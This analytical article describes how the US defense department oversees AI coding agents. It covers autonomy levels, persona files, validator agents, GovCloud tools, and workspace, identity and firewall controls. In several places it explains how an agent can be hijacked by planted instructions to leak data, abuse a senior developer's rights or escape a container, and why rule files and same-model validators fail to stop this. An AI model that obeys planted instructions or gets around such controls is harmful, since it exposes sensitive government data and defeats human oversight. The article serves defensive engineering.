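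What the guidance lacks is a test for leaving levels 0 and 1. It doesn't define "established" governance or say who decides that a team has it, so one team could stay at level 1 for years while another moves on after a week. The Department of War's *AI Autonomy Implementation Guide* has a readiness checklist for pattern 2 that could serve as most of a test. It asks whether the team has:

- registered and approved the agent, with a written scope
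- restricted the agent's permissions to that scope
- logged each action along with the person who triggered it
- prepared a quick way to reverse the agent's changes

The checklist sets no thresholds. For assistive tools, the Department of War does want people to review at least 95% of substantive output before use, but this threshold measures whether they reviewed the output, not how well.

A team could also keep a record of results, for instance by running fifty updates at level 2 and counting how many the developers reject. Rejection seems to be common. Mrozowski, an interviewee in GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*, put the rate at about 70% of AI-generated code. Kevin Walsh of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, said he liked rejection rate as a metric. If developers still reject most of an agent's proposed updates at level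 2, moving to level 4 would mostly fill the review queue with requests they will reject.

Level 4 would probably save less time on a Secret network, because the agent could not start an update until someone brought in the new library through a cross-domain transfer.

### Oversight when nobody is watching

Code.mil separates synchronous work, in which a person follows along, from asynchronous work, in which a person reviews the result after the agent finishes. The type of tool doesn't determine which one applies. A background agent in a code editor is asynchronous even if the developer is working in another window, because nobody is watching the agent.

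When a person is present, they can stop the agent after any response. The main danger is that a tired developer starts accepting suggestions without reading them. The working group considers levels 0 to 2 appropriate in this setting and puts the most emphasis on precise limits for the agent.

Asynchronous work has no such natural stopping points, so the team has to add them. For each stopping point, the team should specify which outputs need approval, what makes them acceptable and who may approve them, and put these rules in the pipeline's configuration. An informal agreement that someone will look at the output is not enough. In the dependency example, the merge request template might include sections for the release notes, test results, a vulnerability scan and a list of any new sub-dependencies, and the team could configure the repository to block the merge until a named person approves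 it.

The guide also lists events that should prompt early human review. For an agent that writes tests, the triggers are a drop in coverage or coverage claims that nobody can independently confirm. For automatic documentation, the trigger is text with no basis in the source code. These triggers are useful because a team can check most of them mechanically, without relying on the agent to detect a problem.

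The tool still affects how much oversight is practical. The Department of War's *Human-Machine Interaction Patterns (HMT)* describes five kinds of interface, from a chat page in a browser to platforms on which agents work through many steps. Code.mil lists levels 0 and 1 as typical for the browser page, up to 2 for a code editor plug-in, and 3 to 5 for agent platforms. The browser page gets the lowest levels partly because it leaves no trace in the project. The guide doesn't require records of level 0 advice and only suggests noting AI-influenced choices in the project's design records. That seems too lenient for classified systems, where an architecture that a model suggested in a chat could shape a program for a decade.

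### Persona files and the validator

The persona file, a text file of standing rules for an agent in a particular role, is the working group's main tool for setting out what a team expects of an agent at every level. According to Code.mil, the file should define the agent's role, the limits on its behavior, the format of its output, how it handles sensitive data, and when it must stop and ask a person. Teams keep the file under version control and review changes to it as they would code. They should also restrict who can edit it, since an attacker who rewrites the file can redirect the agent.

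The suggested roles include a code reviewer, a test planner, a security analyst and a red-team agent that invents hostile test cases. For the dependency update, a persona file might allow the agent to edit the dependency list and the calls to the renamed function, forbid it to change anything else, and require it to stop if the new version adds a library the project has never used.

The guide calls for exact wording. Its example of a bad rule asks the agent to try not to include sensitive information. Its better version forbids the agent to output internet addresses, machine names or credentials under any circumstances, and gives a search pattern for addresses that matches four groups of one to three digits separated by dots. This version is clearer, but the pattern would match four-part software version numbers such as 4.2.10.1, so an agent following the rule could redact the version number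 that a dependency update is supposed to change. The pattern also misses addresses in the newer IPv6 format. A team is unlikely to notice such errors until it tests the rules on its own files.

The validator is an agent that checks other agents' output before a person sees it. In Code.mil's example, a test-planning agent proposes a set of tests. The validator looks for addresses and credentials in the test data, checks that the coverage claims agree with each other, and flags one test as outside the agreed scope. The developer then makes the final decision. The working group recommends that teams write the validator's persona file first, because the validator can catch data leaks without connecting to other systems and teams can try it out safely.

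A validator is probably most useful for tedious checks, which people do badly when they are tired. But it examines finished output, so if an agent at level 3 has already sent a file to an outside server, even a perfect check of the resulting merge request comes too late to prevent the leak. A validator that uses the same model as the agent it checks may also make the same mistakes.

Some companies would let AI reviewers do more. Anthropic, which sells the Claude models and a coding agent, describes a process with layers of agent review in which people review only regulated and critical work. The Pentagon's working group keeps a person in the merge decision through level 4, with the validator as an extra check. The two approaches might differ less in practice, since much military software would count as regulated or critical under Anthropic's approach.

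Teams will have to write most of these files themselves for now, because the working group is still developing the starter set described on Code.mil. The set includes a validator, a code reviewer, a test planner and the six levels as a text file. Code.mil gives a hypothetical example of a team deploying an adapted validator within a few weeks. The working group says it will publish the files when they are ready.

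### Do written rules hold?

A persona file cannot force an agent to do anything. Code.mil calls it a "standing behavioral contract" and distinguishes it from a prompt, but the agent program adds the file's text to the other text it sends to the model. The model usually follows the file, but it may lose track of a rule in a long session, misjudge whether the rule applies, or follow a contrary instruction that someone has hidden in the material it reads. The file also does not change the agent's permissions, so an agent told not to read another program's files may still be able to read them.

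The working group largely accepts this. It recommends several layers, starting with the rules in each persona file, then the validator, then automated scans in the pipeline, and finally a person's approval. It says no single layer is enough. Teams should also test the rules by running the agent on made-up files with fake credentials and addresses and checking the output. These tests belong in the pipeline, so that they run again whenever something changes.

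How much the layers add depends on whether they miss the same leaks. Suppose an agent's own rules miss 5% of leaks and the validator, tested separately, misses 10%. If the errors are independent, only 0.5% of leaks get past both. But if both agents run on the same model and overlook the same unusual kind of password, nearly every leak of that kind gets through, and the overall figure could approach 5%. Pipeline scans are valuable because they fail in different ways from a language model. For example, a misleading comment in the code does not affect a scanner that searches for the format of a cloud access key.

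Testing has limits too. An agent that passes 100 leak tests without an error could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, fail on up to about 3% of similar inputs. At that rate, an agent that handles fifty files with sensitive content a day would leak one or two of them. An attacker will also look for inputs unlike the tests. The results apply to the model tested, so a vendor's update can make them out of date. Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent will behave under attack, but they are still worth running because they take little effort and will catch badly written rules like the one about addresses.

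The objection therefore holds for persona files used alone, but only partly for the guide. The guide's levels are easier to enforce than the rules in a persona file because most correspond to permissions a team can set. At levels 0 and 1, the team can leave out the tools for editing files and running commands. Level 3 needs a restricted environment, and level 4 needs an account that can open merge requests but not approve them. Later sections cover products that apply such controls.

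Persona files are still useful for judgments that permissions cannot express, such as when a change is odd enough to ask about. Where a mistake by the agent would cause serious harm, the team should use a permission and treat the rule in the file as only a reminder.

### Groups of agents

Oversight gets harder when several agents share a job. Code.mil distinguishes two arrangements. In an orchestrated group, one agent divides the goal into tasks, gives them to specialized agents and collects the results. The working group recommends this as the default, at levels 3 and 4. In what the working group calls an emergent swarm, the agents coordinate without a fixed leader. It puts swarms at levels 4 and 5 and reserves them for teams with formal governance and a good record of managing agents.

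The distinction matters mainly because a person can review an orchestrated group's plan before work starts. The person can see that the lead agent will assign one agent to upgrade the library, another to fix the calls and a third to write tests, and can object to any of it. A self-organizing group may have no such plan. The person can still set the goal and the boundaries, watch for strange behavior and intervene, but it will be hard to predict what the agents will do.

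The person's job becomes more like running a team than reviewing code. According to Code.mil, it involves turning a mission need into a goal with clear success criteria, noticing when agents are repeating work without making progress, and reconstructing events from the logs. The lead agent needs limits too, including which tasks it may hand out and when it must ask a person. Every action should leave a record of the original goal, the agent that ordered the action, and the tool or resource involved.

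Errors can also build on each other. If the first agent picks the wrong version of the logging library, the second might adapt the application to it, the third might write tests that match the adapted code, and a fourth might report that all the tests pass. Every step is consistent with the one before, but the result is still wrong. The working group recommends checks between agents and trial runs with known bad inputs. For example, a team could plant a vulnerable version of the library at the start and see whether any agent stops it.

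In the guide's example of a well-run group, a technical lead sets a goal and the lead agent distributes the analysis, coding, testing and security work. The agent refers one security finding back to the technical lead, who evaluates a summary and approves the merge request with one modification. The human only sets the goal and makes one decision, without the plan review that Code.mil requires elsewhere. The summary is also AI output, and it may omit the problem the technical lead needed to know about. If the feature included a login change, the binding rule on critical code would apply, and reading a summary seems unlikely to satisfy it.

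The Department of War's continuum guidance calls its fourth pattern, systems that continuously improve themselves, aspirational and advises teams to treat any use of them as an experiment. This is partly out of date, because the page mentions OpenAI's o1 among current tools and agents have become far more capable since then. The guidance also gives the reason that government frameworks assume an identifiable person is accountable for critical decisions. That reason still applies, because a system that rewrites and releases its own code would remove that person.

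### Which approvals belong to the government

Contractors write much of the Pentagon's software, so the person reviewing an agent's work is often not a government employee. Code.mil's guide says approval should follow the program's government oversight structure rather than go to the nearest qualified reviewer. Each program should state, for every autonomy level, which approvals require a government employee and which a contractor may give, but the guide does not specify these itself.

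For the dependency update, a reasonable division of approvals might start from how much each one commits the government to. A contractor's senior engineer could approve proposed edits at level 2 and merge routine updates at level 4. A government technical lead would approve updates to security libraries and any decision to raise a task to a higher level. At level 5 nobody approves individual changes, so the executive authorization replaces those approvals and should come from a government official.

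Sending everything to the government for approval probably wouldn't work. One government lead may oversee several contractor teams, and would soon start approving a queue of overnight merge requests without reading them. Some officials in the oversight chain may also be unable to judge a code change. A contracting officer's representative, for example, monitors whether a contractor delivers what the contract requires. A program could have a contractor's engineer review the code and a government lead accept the risk. It should then record both names, because the working group holds whoever reviews and approves the work accountable, and here those would be different people.

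Some autonomy decisions affect more than one team. If five contractors build parts of one system and each sets its own levels, an agent working at level 4 on one part could change a shared interface that another team edits only by hand. Code.mil advises teams to report their autonomy decisions to the program for system-level review, and suggests tracking some of them on a risk dashboard. It leaves the rules for that review to future guidance, so for now the government program office must decide whether one contractor's agents may make changes that affect another contractor's work.

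## Coding agents in the government cloud

At any level of autonomy, a team needs an agent that officials have authorized to receive its data. AWS sells one for CUI called Kiro, which is available as a code editor and a command-line tool. Kiro turns a developer's request into a written specification before writing the code. On June 25, 2026, AWS (2026) announced that Kiro had FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 authorization in GovCloud, two isolated regions of Amazon's cloud for sensitive government work. All three authorizations are for unclassified data.

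AWS (2026) launched Kiro in GovCloud on February 16 for customers with "elevated compliance needs". But Beach wrote in Amazon's launch post, *Kiro loves regulated workloads*, that the company was only beginning to seek the authorizations. Although Kiro was available in GovCloud, Pentagon teams could not use it for CUI until late June, four months after the launch.

### How a request reaches the model

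Where Kiro sends a developer's questions depends on how the developer logs in. Amazon ships the same installer to commercial and government customers, according to Kiro's *Authentication*, but government users sign in through an address that contains "us-gov-home". Amazon's login service, IAM Identity Center, then routes their traffic to GovCloud. An agency can also connect its own identity provider, and Kiro then gives each user a paid subscription at first login. GitHub, Google and personal Amazon logins do not work in GovCloud.

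Those personal logins work in the commercial version, which is the same program. If the developer signs in with a GitHub account, the files go to the commercial service, which stores individual users' content in Northern Virginia and may use it to improve the product, including by training models, unless the user opts out. A security team that checks only which software is on a laptop will miss this, because the same installed program can be approved or can leak data depending on the account. The team should also block Kiro's commercial addresses on networks where people handle CUI.

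After login, Kiro sends the question and the relevant files to Amazon's Bedrock service. Customers on restricted networks can use a private connection, so the developer's machine needs no internet access. Kiro is still unsuitable for an air-gapped network, because the model runs in Amazon's data center.

Amazon's descriptions of where the model runs differ slightly. Kiro's *AWS GovCloud Support* places it in the western GovCloud region for all government customers. Kiro's *Supported regions* places it in the region where an administrator created the customer's profile, and Kiro's *Data protection*, which Amazon updated in October 2026, lists both regions. In all three descriptions, requests stay inside GovCloud, and Amazon excludes government customers from the worldwide routing it uses for some commercial models. An authorizing official drawing the system's boundary should still ask Amazon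 which description is current.

If Amazon needs to store content it receives, it does so in the profile's region, so an eastern customer's stored data stays in the east even when the model runs in the west. Amazon encrypts stored content with its own keys by default, but administrators can supply keys they manage. A Pentagon program would probably need to manage its own keys to meet DISA's rule on encryption keys.

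Amazon says it doesn't use enterprise customers' content to improve Kiro, and it turns off collection for that purpose in GovCloud by default. It may still keep some traffic to detect abuse. For OpenAI's GPT models, Kiro's policy lets Amazon keep requests for up to 30 days if an automated filter flags them. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the same retention applies to all requests, and Amazon's staff may read the flagged ones. The policy applies to every Kiro user and makes no exception for GovCloud. Security code could plausibly trigger such a filter, because a test for a login flaw can look like an attack. A team handling CUI should find out where Amazon would keep the flagged copy and who could open it.

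### What the authorization covers

The authorization covers Amazon's service in the two GovCloud regions. Amazon protects the underlying cloud, while customers are responsible for their content and for how they configure the services they use. Customers are therefore also responsible for securing the developer's computer and the code repository.

Kiro supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link an agent to databases, documents and other tools. If the personnel team connects Kiro to a bug tracker on an ordinary commercial cloud, the agent might post an error message there that contains a service member's record. Kiro's IL5 authorization would not extend to the bug tracker. The official who signs the application's ATO has to consider each such connection, and the simplest rule is to allow only those approved for the same data.

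AI Radar's *Kiro achieves FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 authorization in AWS GovCloud (US)* (2026), a summary that a language model wrote for an automated news site, overstates what the authorization allows. It says the authorization covers "even some classified data", but classified data starts at IL6. It also says Pentagon programs will face no "additional authorization overhead", but a provisional authorization doesn't replace a mission's own ATO.

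The models also have their own approvals. In its June newsletter, AWS (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-5.4, two open OpenAI models and four of NVIDIA's Nemotron models as newly approved for FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5. It described Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 only as "available" in GovCloud. A team at IL5 can't assume this difference is just loose marketing language, though it may be. Before a developer picks a model from Kiro's menu, someone should check that model against Amazon's list of authorized services.

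### What the government version leaves out

AI Radar was more reliable about Kiro's features. It reported that the GovCloud version lacked the autonomous mode and offered only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Amazon's documentation confirms both points. According to Kiro's *Common Questions*, autonomous mode is available only in Kiro Web, the browser version, which Kiro's documentation lists as available only in Northern Virginia. The June newsletter describes two new models joining Sonnet 4.5 in GovCloud, so Sonnet 4.5 was the only model Kiro's government users had until then.

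In autonomous mode, a developer gives the agent a whole task. According to Kiro's *Autonomous mode*, the agent plans the work, copies the repository into an isolated environment and assigns the steps to specialized sub-agents. It then opens a merge request, answers reviewers' comments and pushes corrections, but it never merges the change itself. This is level 4 on the Pentagon's scale, while the GovCloud version is better suited to levels 0 to 3.

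The omission of Kiro's browser version is probably not a deliberate security measure, or at least not mainly one, although AI Radar presents it that way. Kiro also runs in Frankfurt, where commercial customers don't get the browser version either, so Amazon may just not have extended it beyond its first region. Anyone who treats its absence as a safeguard could lose that safeguard if Amazon adds it later.

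Other features are already narrowing the gap. Kiro's *Changelog* describes command-line workflows that assign work to sub-agents, which can run in the background, and a memory feature that lets the agent carry what it learned in one session into later ones. The agent might remember that the tests need a sample database, but it might also bring up a detail from a CUI project while the developer is working on something else. Amazon does not specify whether GovCloud customers have these features, so an official who approved Kiro in June should check before allowing an update.

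A team could also try to build its own unattended agent by running the command-line tool from a script. Kiro supports this in general, but users create the necessary key on the website that hosts the browser version, and Amazon's GovCloud instructions don't mention keys.

Until June 30, Kiro's authorization was of little use to Pentagon teams working on national security systems, because the department had ordered its personnel to remove Anthropic's products from those systems during a contract dispute. (A federal judge ruled in August that the department had acted illegally.) On June 30, Amazon added GPT-5.4 and NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3 Super in the western region. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 and NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super 120B now available on Kiro* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 at 1.2 times Kiro's standard rate and Nemotron at a quarter of it. Nemotron is cheap partly because it uses only 12 billion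 of its 120 billion parameters at a time.

By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 were available in both GovCloud regions. They can take in about a million tokens (word fragments) at once, roughly four times as many as GPT-5.4 or Nemotron in Kiro. Government teams no longer have to settle for much older models in GovCloud. Prices there are about 20% higher than commercial ones, according to Kiro's *Questions courantes*, the French version of its help page.

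### Claude Code at FedRAMP High

On July 7, 2026, Anthropic instead released a public beta of its coding agent, Claude Code, inside Claude for Government Desktop, an application that agencies install on the devices they manage. Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026) describes a FedRAMP High environment for the model and mentions no impact level.

A civilian agency could use Claude Code for a benefits system under the agency's own ATO. A Pentagon team with CUI would need a tool with a provisional authorization at IL4 or IL5, because FedRAMP High is not enough. Anthropic did not announce such an authorization.

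| | Kiro in GovCloud | Claude Code for government |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Authorized June 25, 2026 | Public beta from July 7, 2026 |
| Announced approvals | FedRAMP High, IL4, IL5 | FedRAMP High |
| Companies whose models it offers | Anthropic, OpenAI, NVIDIA | Anthropic |
| Where the agency can find past sessions | In its own cloud storage, if it turns on prompt logging | On each user's device |

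The last row affects investigations. Anthropic keeps conversation history on the agency's device, which leaves fewer copies of sensitive material in the cloud. It also provides a tamper-evident audit log, but the log it describes for administrators records administrative actions, such as permission changes. An investigator would probably need the device itself to learn which files an agent had read. Kiro's prompt logs collect conversations in one place, which gives the agency another store of CUI to protect. GovCloud customers lacked this option at launch and got it in July, according to AI Radar. Central logs would make it easier for a Pentagon program to meet the audit requirement in DoWI 8430.01.

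Anthropic's beta offers controls that matter to a large agency. Administrators can decide what the agent may connect to, choose which models each group may use, and set a hard spending cap. The cap matters because an agent stuck in a loop can run up a bill overnight, and federal law restricts agencies from spending more than Congress has appropriated. Anthropic also requires two of its own people to approve sensitive operations on its side. It shares a summary of a penetration test, in which testers try to break into the product, with customers who sign a nondisclosure agreement, so outsiders have to take much of the security case on trust.

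### The call for tools for tens of thousands of developers

On February 19, three days after Kiro became available in GovCloud, the Army Contracting Command asked companies for coding tools on a much larger scale. It issued the call, numbered CDAO_26-01, for the Army and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Officials wrote that military developers lacked "standardized, enterprise-wide access" to tools common in private companies, and that this slowed the delivery of important software.

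The officials wanted two kinds of product, one that assists developers inside their code editors and another that works from the command line. MeriTalk reported that the command-line agents were to handle testing, debugging and deployment "with human oversight". The other requirements, as DefenseScoop's *DOD wants AI-enabled coding tools for ‘tens of thousands’ of users* described them, included:

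- FedRAMP High and IL5 authorization for the tool or its infrastructure, or the ability to get it
- versions for customer-managed clouds, on-site servers and air-gapped networks as well as the vendor's own cloud
- support for tens of thousands of users on ordinary desktops, virtual desktops and web-based workspaces
- a built-in way to show which code AI had generated

Allowing companies to bid before they had IL5 authorization was sensible, because many commercial agents were new to government. The air-gap requirement was harder to meet. The version of Kiro that Amazon offers in GovCloud would not qualify, so a separate version would be needed. The labeling requirement would have helped with a gap in the later DoWI 8430.01, which does not require AI-generated changes to be labeled.

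Companies had until March 6 to submit short proposals. Officials would then invite some of them to give a pitch and possibly a demonstration, and ask the strongest for a detailed offer. The process did not publicly reach those stages. Sweetspot's *Call for Solution* (2026), an entry on a contract-tracking site, reports that the notice "was later canceled in its entirety". The entry also mentions as many as 100,000 users.

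The Army probably canceled the call. Sweetspot, a contract tracker, is the only public source for the cancellation, but such trackers draw on official notices, and "in its entirety" sounds like a contracting officer's phrase. Tradewind AI's *AI-Enabled Software Development Coding Capabilities* (2026), an official repost of the February call, doesn't mention the cancellation, but it directs readers to the government's contracting site for the authoritative version. Sweetspot gives no date or reason. The most likely date is April 20, when officials last changed the description, more than six weeks after the deadline.

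No award or replacement call appears to be public. The department might have bought tools through another contract, left the choice to each service, or dropped the idea, but there is no good evidence for any of these. Kiro's authorization in June gave programs a product they could use at IL5, but nothing public connects it to the canceled call, and an authorization does not include money for licenses.

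### GenAI.mil

The department did expand GenAI.mil, a website where its personnel use commercial AI models. The site opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and a potential audience of more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It added ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and Grok, from Elon Musk's companies, on August 31, 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that all three are at IL5, according to the Pentagon's announcements. Anthropic's Claude was also meant to be on the site, but the contract dispute derailed the plan.

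GenAI.mil isn't a substitute for the tools in the February call. Officials said the ChatGPT version mainly offers chat, files, projects and custom assistants, mostly for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administrative work. A developer can presumably paste in a function and ask what is wrong with it, or upload a file and ask for a test, but must then copy the answer back by hand. This is level 0 or 1 on the Pentagon's scale. The model can't search a repository or run the tests. Officials said more features would follow, which could include a coding agent.

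For a small job, such as explaining an unfamiliar error, chat may be good enough. The AI system also receives only what someone chooses to share. Chat helps less on larger jobs. A developer who used GenAI.mil to fix the inspection dates in the earlier example would still have to find the broken line, which was most of the afternoon's work.

### What the Army team's 75 percent measures

The most detailed public account of AI in IL5 software work is AWS's *Army R&D team uses agentic engineering to build secure, compliant code*. It credits GovCloud and "AI-powered agentic engineering" with cutting the time for critical software delivery processes by up to 75%. That figure does not measure how much faster AI agents made programmers.

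Before the change, a research program typically needed 12 months to get authorization, contracts and a working cloud environment. Now programs can have a first usable product running in as little as 3 months, a 75% reduction. This comparison is with the older process and doesn't include a matched group of programs that used the new environment without AI.

The 12 months cover setting up a development environment, while the 3 months also include building a first product, so the comparison understates the improvement. But "as little as" means that 3 months is the best case, and Amazon does not report how many other programs there were or how long they took.

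Most of the saving seems to come from sharing an authorization. The Army team built one environment on GovCloud and obtained an ATO for it at IL5. New programs join that environment and inherit its security controls instead of going through the full authorization process alone. Automated rules set up the accounts and block actions such as opening a port to the internet. Each user has to pass identity and device checks before reaching a project, but outside partners no longer need a government laptop or a dedicated circuit. In one program, where several companies had to write control software together, the Army team connected them in weeks, which used to take most of a year.

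None of this requires a language model. Amazon says the team added AI "most recently", after the shared environment was in use. One AI agent checks code against all 286 rules in a Security Technical Implementation Guide (STIG), a Pentagon security checklist, and writes a report for a person to review. Amazon says this takes 2 to 3 hours, down from 3 weeks. Even if every program had to complete that check once in its first year, removing it would account for only about 3 of the 39 weeks saved.

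The check could still be the more important result for coding agents, because a team can repeat it whenever the code changes. Its value depends on accuracy, which Amazon doesn't report. If the agent wrongly passed 2% of the rules, a report on 286 rules would contain five or six mistakes, and a reviewer who looked only at the failures would miss them. It is also unclear whether the 2 to 3 hours include the human review. A fair test would give the agent code with known violations and compare its report with one from experienced assessors.

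The team's other AI tool is a chat agent "integrated with coding capabilities". Engineers use it to search and summarize program data, and Amazon says some tasks that took hours now take less than five minutes. Amazon does not describe the agent writing any software that programs deliver. It lists AI-assisted code review as a possible future use and mentions Kiro only as a tool the team could add.

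According to the public account, people designed the shared environment, wrote the control software and reviewed the compliance reports, while AI checked rules and answered questions. Four Amazon employees wrote the account. They do not name the Army unit or quote anyone from it, and they have an obvious interest in selling the same design to other programs. The engineering they describe is plausible, and other commands could learn from the shared authorization even if they never buy an agent.

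### Thirty-three apps beside the operators

US Transportation Command moves troops and cargo for the whole military. When the war with Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began in February 2026, the command's leaders brought data scientists and engineers from a separate building onto the floor of its operations center. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said they produced roughly 33 apps in the first two weeks (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

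That is more than two a day. Operators brought their problems to the specialists, who had to deliver a first working version within 24 hours and then improve it with the operators' feedback. They built everything in Maven Smart System, a data and AI platform from Palantir. Maven already combined many of the command's data feeds, so nobody had to find data and negotiate access to it before building each app.

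AI did some of the work inside the finished apps. One read incoming State Department cables and summarized those that might affect transport, such as a country's new restriction on military flights. Another summarized the previous day's movements for the commander in about 15 seconds, a task that Samuelson said used to take four or five people hours. This comparison doesn't show how quickly the app itself was developed.

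It isn't public whether AI wrote any of the code for the 33 apps. The specialists may have used a coding agent, Palantir's own development tools, ordinary programming or some mixture. Vincent's article doesn't identify a coding tool, and Samuelson credited Maven and having the specialists on the floor, so citing the apps as evidence for coding agents is guesswork. It also isn't clear which network the specialists used. Maven can hold classified intelligence, so the work may have been done above IL5.

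The number also includes dashboards and early prototypes, and only some of them are still in use. A prototype that fails after a day can be a good result, because the operators have learned with little effort that they don't need it. Under DoWI 8430.01, the command now needs component lists and security evidence for the surviving apps that its specialists first built in a day.

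## Coder workspaces and access control for people and agents

Officials can authorize a tool such as Kiro for CUI without deciding which repositories, passwords and servers an agent may reach on a particular job. Each program decides this in its own development environment. Coder, whose customers include defense and intelligence organizations, sells a platform for this. Customers install it on their own servers, and their developers and agents work in the same kind of workspace.

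A central server, the control plane, creates the workspaces and keeps the records. Coder's own agent, Coder Agents, also runs its loop there. To run a command from the model, the control plane connects to a workspace, runs it there and returns the result to the model. According to Coder, the workspace therefore needs no agent software or key to a model. Customers can also run another company's agent, such as Claude Code, inside the workspace.

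In *AI Agents Are Already in Your Codebase. Is Your Infrastructure Ready*, a post on Coder's blog, Jiang (2026) divides the defenses into a workspace template, a gateway for model calls and a network filter. Jiang borrows programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" threat model: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak secrets if someone plants instructions in what it reads. Removing all three would make the agent nearly useless, so the practical question is which one to restrict for a given task. A library upgrade needs the code and an outside package, so the obvious choice is to cut the agent's ability to send data out.

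### What a template settles in advance

Coder builds each workspace from a template, which is a file in Terraform, a language for describing computing infrastructure. The template specifies the tools, credentials and network access that the workspace starts with.

The main security benefit is that the agent no longer runs on a laptop. As Jiang points out, it would inherit the developer's browser sessions, login keys and entire file system there. In a workspace, it starts with whatever the template's author put there. Templates also keep developers' setups consistent, which makes it easier for an official to know what a system's ATO covers.

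But a template enforces only the restrictions its author writes into it. Coder warns that, by default, agent workspaces have the same network access and permissions as workspaces the developer creates by hand. For highly sensitive environments, it advises separate templates with tighter network rules. Coder Agents normally chooses a template by reading the descriptions of those the developer may use, so a vague description could lead it to create a workspace with internet access. Administrators can hide templates from agents, and on a system with CUI they should probably hide every permissive one.

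NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* is a useful check on all this. It comes from the company's AI Red Team, whose members attack AI systems to find weaknesses. The team treats three controls as mandatory:

- blocking network connections except to known destinations
- blocking the agent from writing files outside its workspace
- blocking the agent from changing configuration files anywhere

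NVIDIA uses "workspace" for something like the project folder, while a Coder workspace is a whole computing environment that a developer and an agent may share. If the agent changes a startup file in the home directory, that file runs the next time the developer opens a terminal there. Moving the agent off the laptop doesn't prevent this, so the template's author has to add the file restrictions. The restrictions should also cover the agent's persona file.

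NVIDIA says the operating system should enforce these limits, because an agent program can inspect a command before it starts but loses control once that command launches another program. NVIDIA also recommends virtual machines over ordinary containers. Containers share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a kernel flaw could let code escape a workspace and take over the host.

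### Whose name the agent works under

Coder Agents acts under the identity and permissions of the developer who made the request, not under an identity of its own. Coder presents this as a strength. There is no shared bot account, so every command and merge request can be traced to a person. The agent also cannot open another developer's workspace.

This design prevents the "confused deputy" problem described in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), in which someone manipulates an agent with broader rights than their own into acting for them. With Coder Agents, a junior developer gains no extra access by asking the agent, because it has only that developer's rights. But an attacker who gets a senior developer's agent to read hidden instructions in a file can still try to use all of the senior developer's rights.

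The Australian agency wrote the guidance with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and counterparts in Britain, Canada and New Zealand. They want developers to build each agent as "a distinct principal", with its own keys or certificates, and systems to refuse any agent missing from a trusted registry. *Back to the Future*, a post by two staff members of the US standards institute NIST, similarly calls for agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates them. It argues that when an agent runs commands as the user, it becomes harder to prove afterward who did what.

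Coder can partly address this objection because its chat history contains the agent's work, so an investigator with access to the control plane can often separate the agent's commands from the developer's. But the repository server records only the developer's name, so the investigator must compare timestamps across the two systems, and matching timestamps are weak evidence.

A distinct identity could work as follows, using two existing standards that Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, are considering for agents:

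1. When the agent starts, an identity service checks which program is running and issues it a certificate. SPIFFE, a framework for giving identities to software, covers this step.
2. The agent presents the certificate to an authorization server and asks to work for a named developer.
3. The server returns a token that names both of them and permits changes to one repository for one hour. OAuth, a standard for delegating access, covers this step.
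4. The repository server checks the token on each request and logs both names.

The permissions in step 3 are hard to choose. Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the agent's user may see the result. Classified programs already have this problem with compilations of unclassified facts.

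NIST has not settled these questions. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session by one of the paper's coauthors. The project page from NIST's cybersecurity center (the NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and still invites more, but it has no finished practice guide. For now, programs that buy a platform have to design this part themselves. Coder recommends giving the agent its own key for each outside service, with the fewest permissions it needs. This is a partial remedy, and the customer sets it up in the template.

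### Credentials that expire

Anyone who copies a static key can use it, and agents create many chances to copy one. NIST notes that keys and tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. A 90-day token stolen from yesterday's log might work for nearly three more months, whereas a one-hour token would already have expired. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job ends, and fresh ones for each high-impact action. NIST also points to tokens that work only if the sender proves possession of a matching private key, so a copied token isn't enough by itself.

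Coder keeps the keys for model providers in the control plane and out of the workspace. The template's author decides how other credentials, such as database passwords and cloud keys, reach the workspace. NVIDIA recommends starting with few or no credentials and adding only those the task requires. Ideally, a credential broker, a separate service that hands out short-lived tokens, would provide them without giving the agent direct access to the secrets.

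Short lifetimes don't limit what a credential permits before it expires. An agent that follows a planted instruction while its token is valid can still use that token, and five minutes is enough time to delete a branch. An overnight job also needs its token renewed, and the agent keeps receiving renewals even if an attacker is now directing it. Narrow permissions are therefore more important than short lifetimes, though a program should use both. A program on an air-gapped network must also run the services that issue and renew tokens inside that network, because it can't reach an outside identity provider.

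### The network list

Coder's *Agent Firewall* describes a filter that runs in the workspace and blocks web requests unless a rule allows them. A rule can specify a domain, a path within it and a method, such as GET for fetching data or POST for sending it. The firewall covers agents that run in a terminal, including a customer's own agents.

In Coder's (2025) standard example, an agent tries to post sensitive data to an attacker's website. The site isn't on the firewall's allowlist, so the firewall blocks the request, logs it and notifies the security team. But the same list allows the entire GitHub API, so an agent could still send data to an attacker's GitHub account. A more careful rule would allow only the program's own repository and the methods the task needs.

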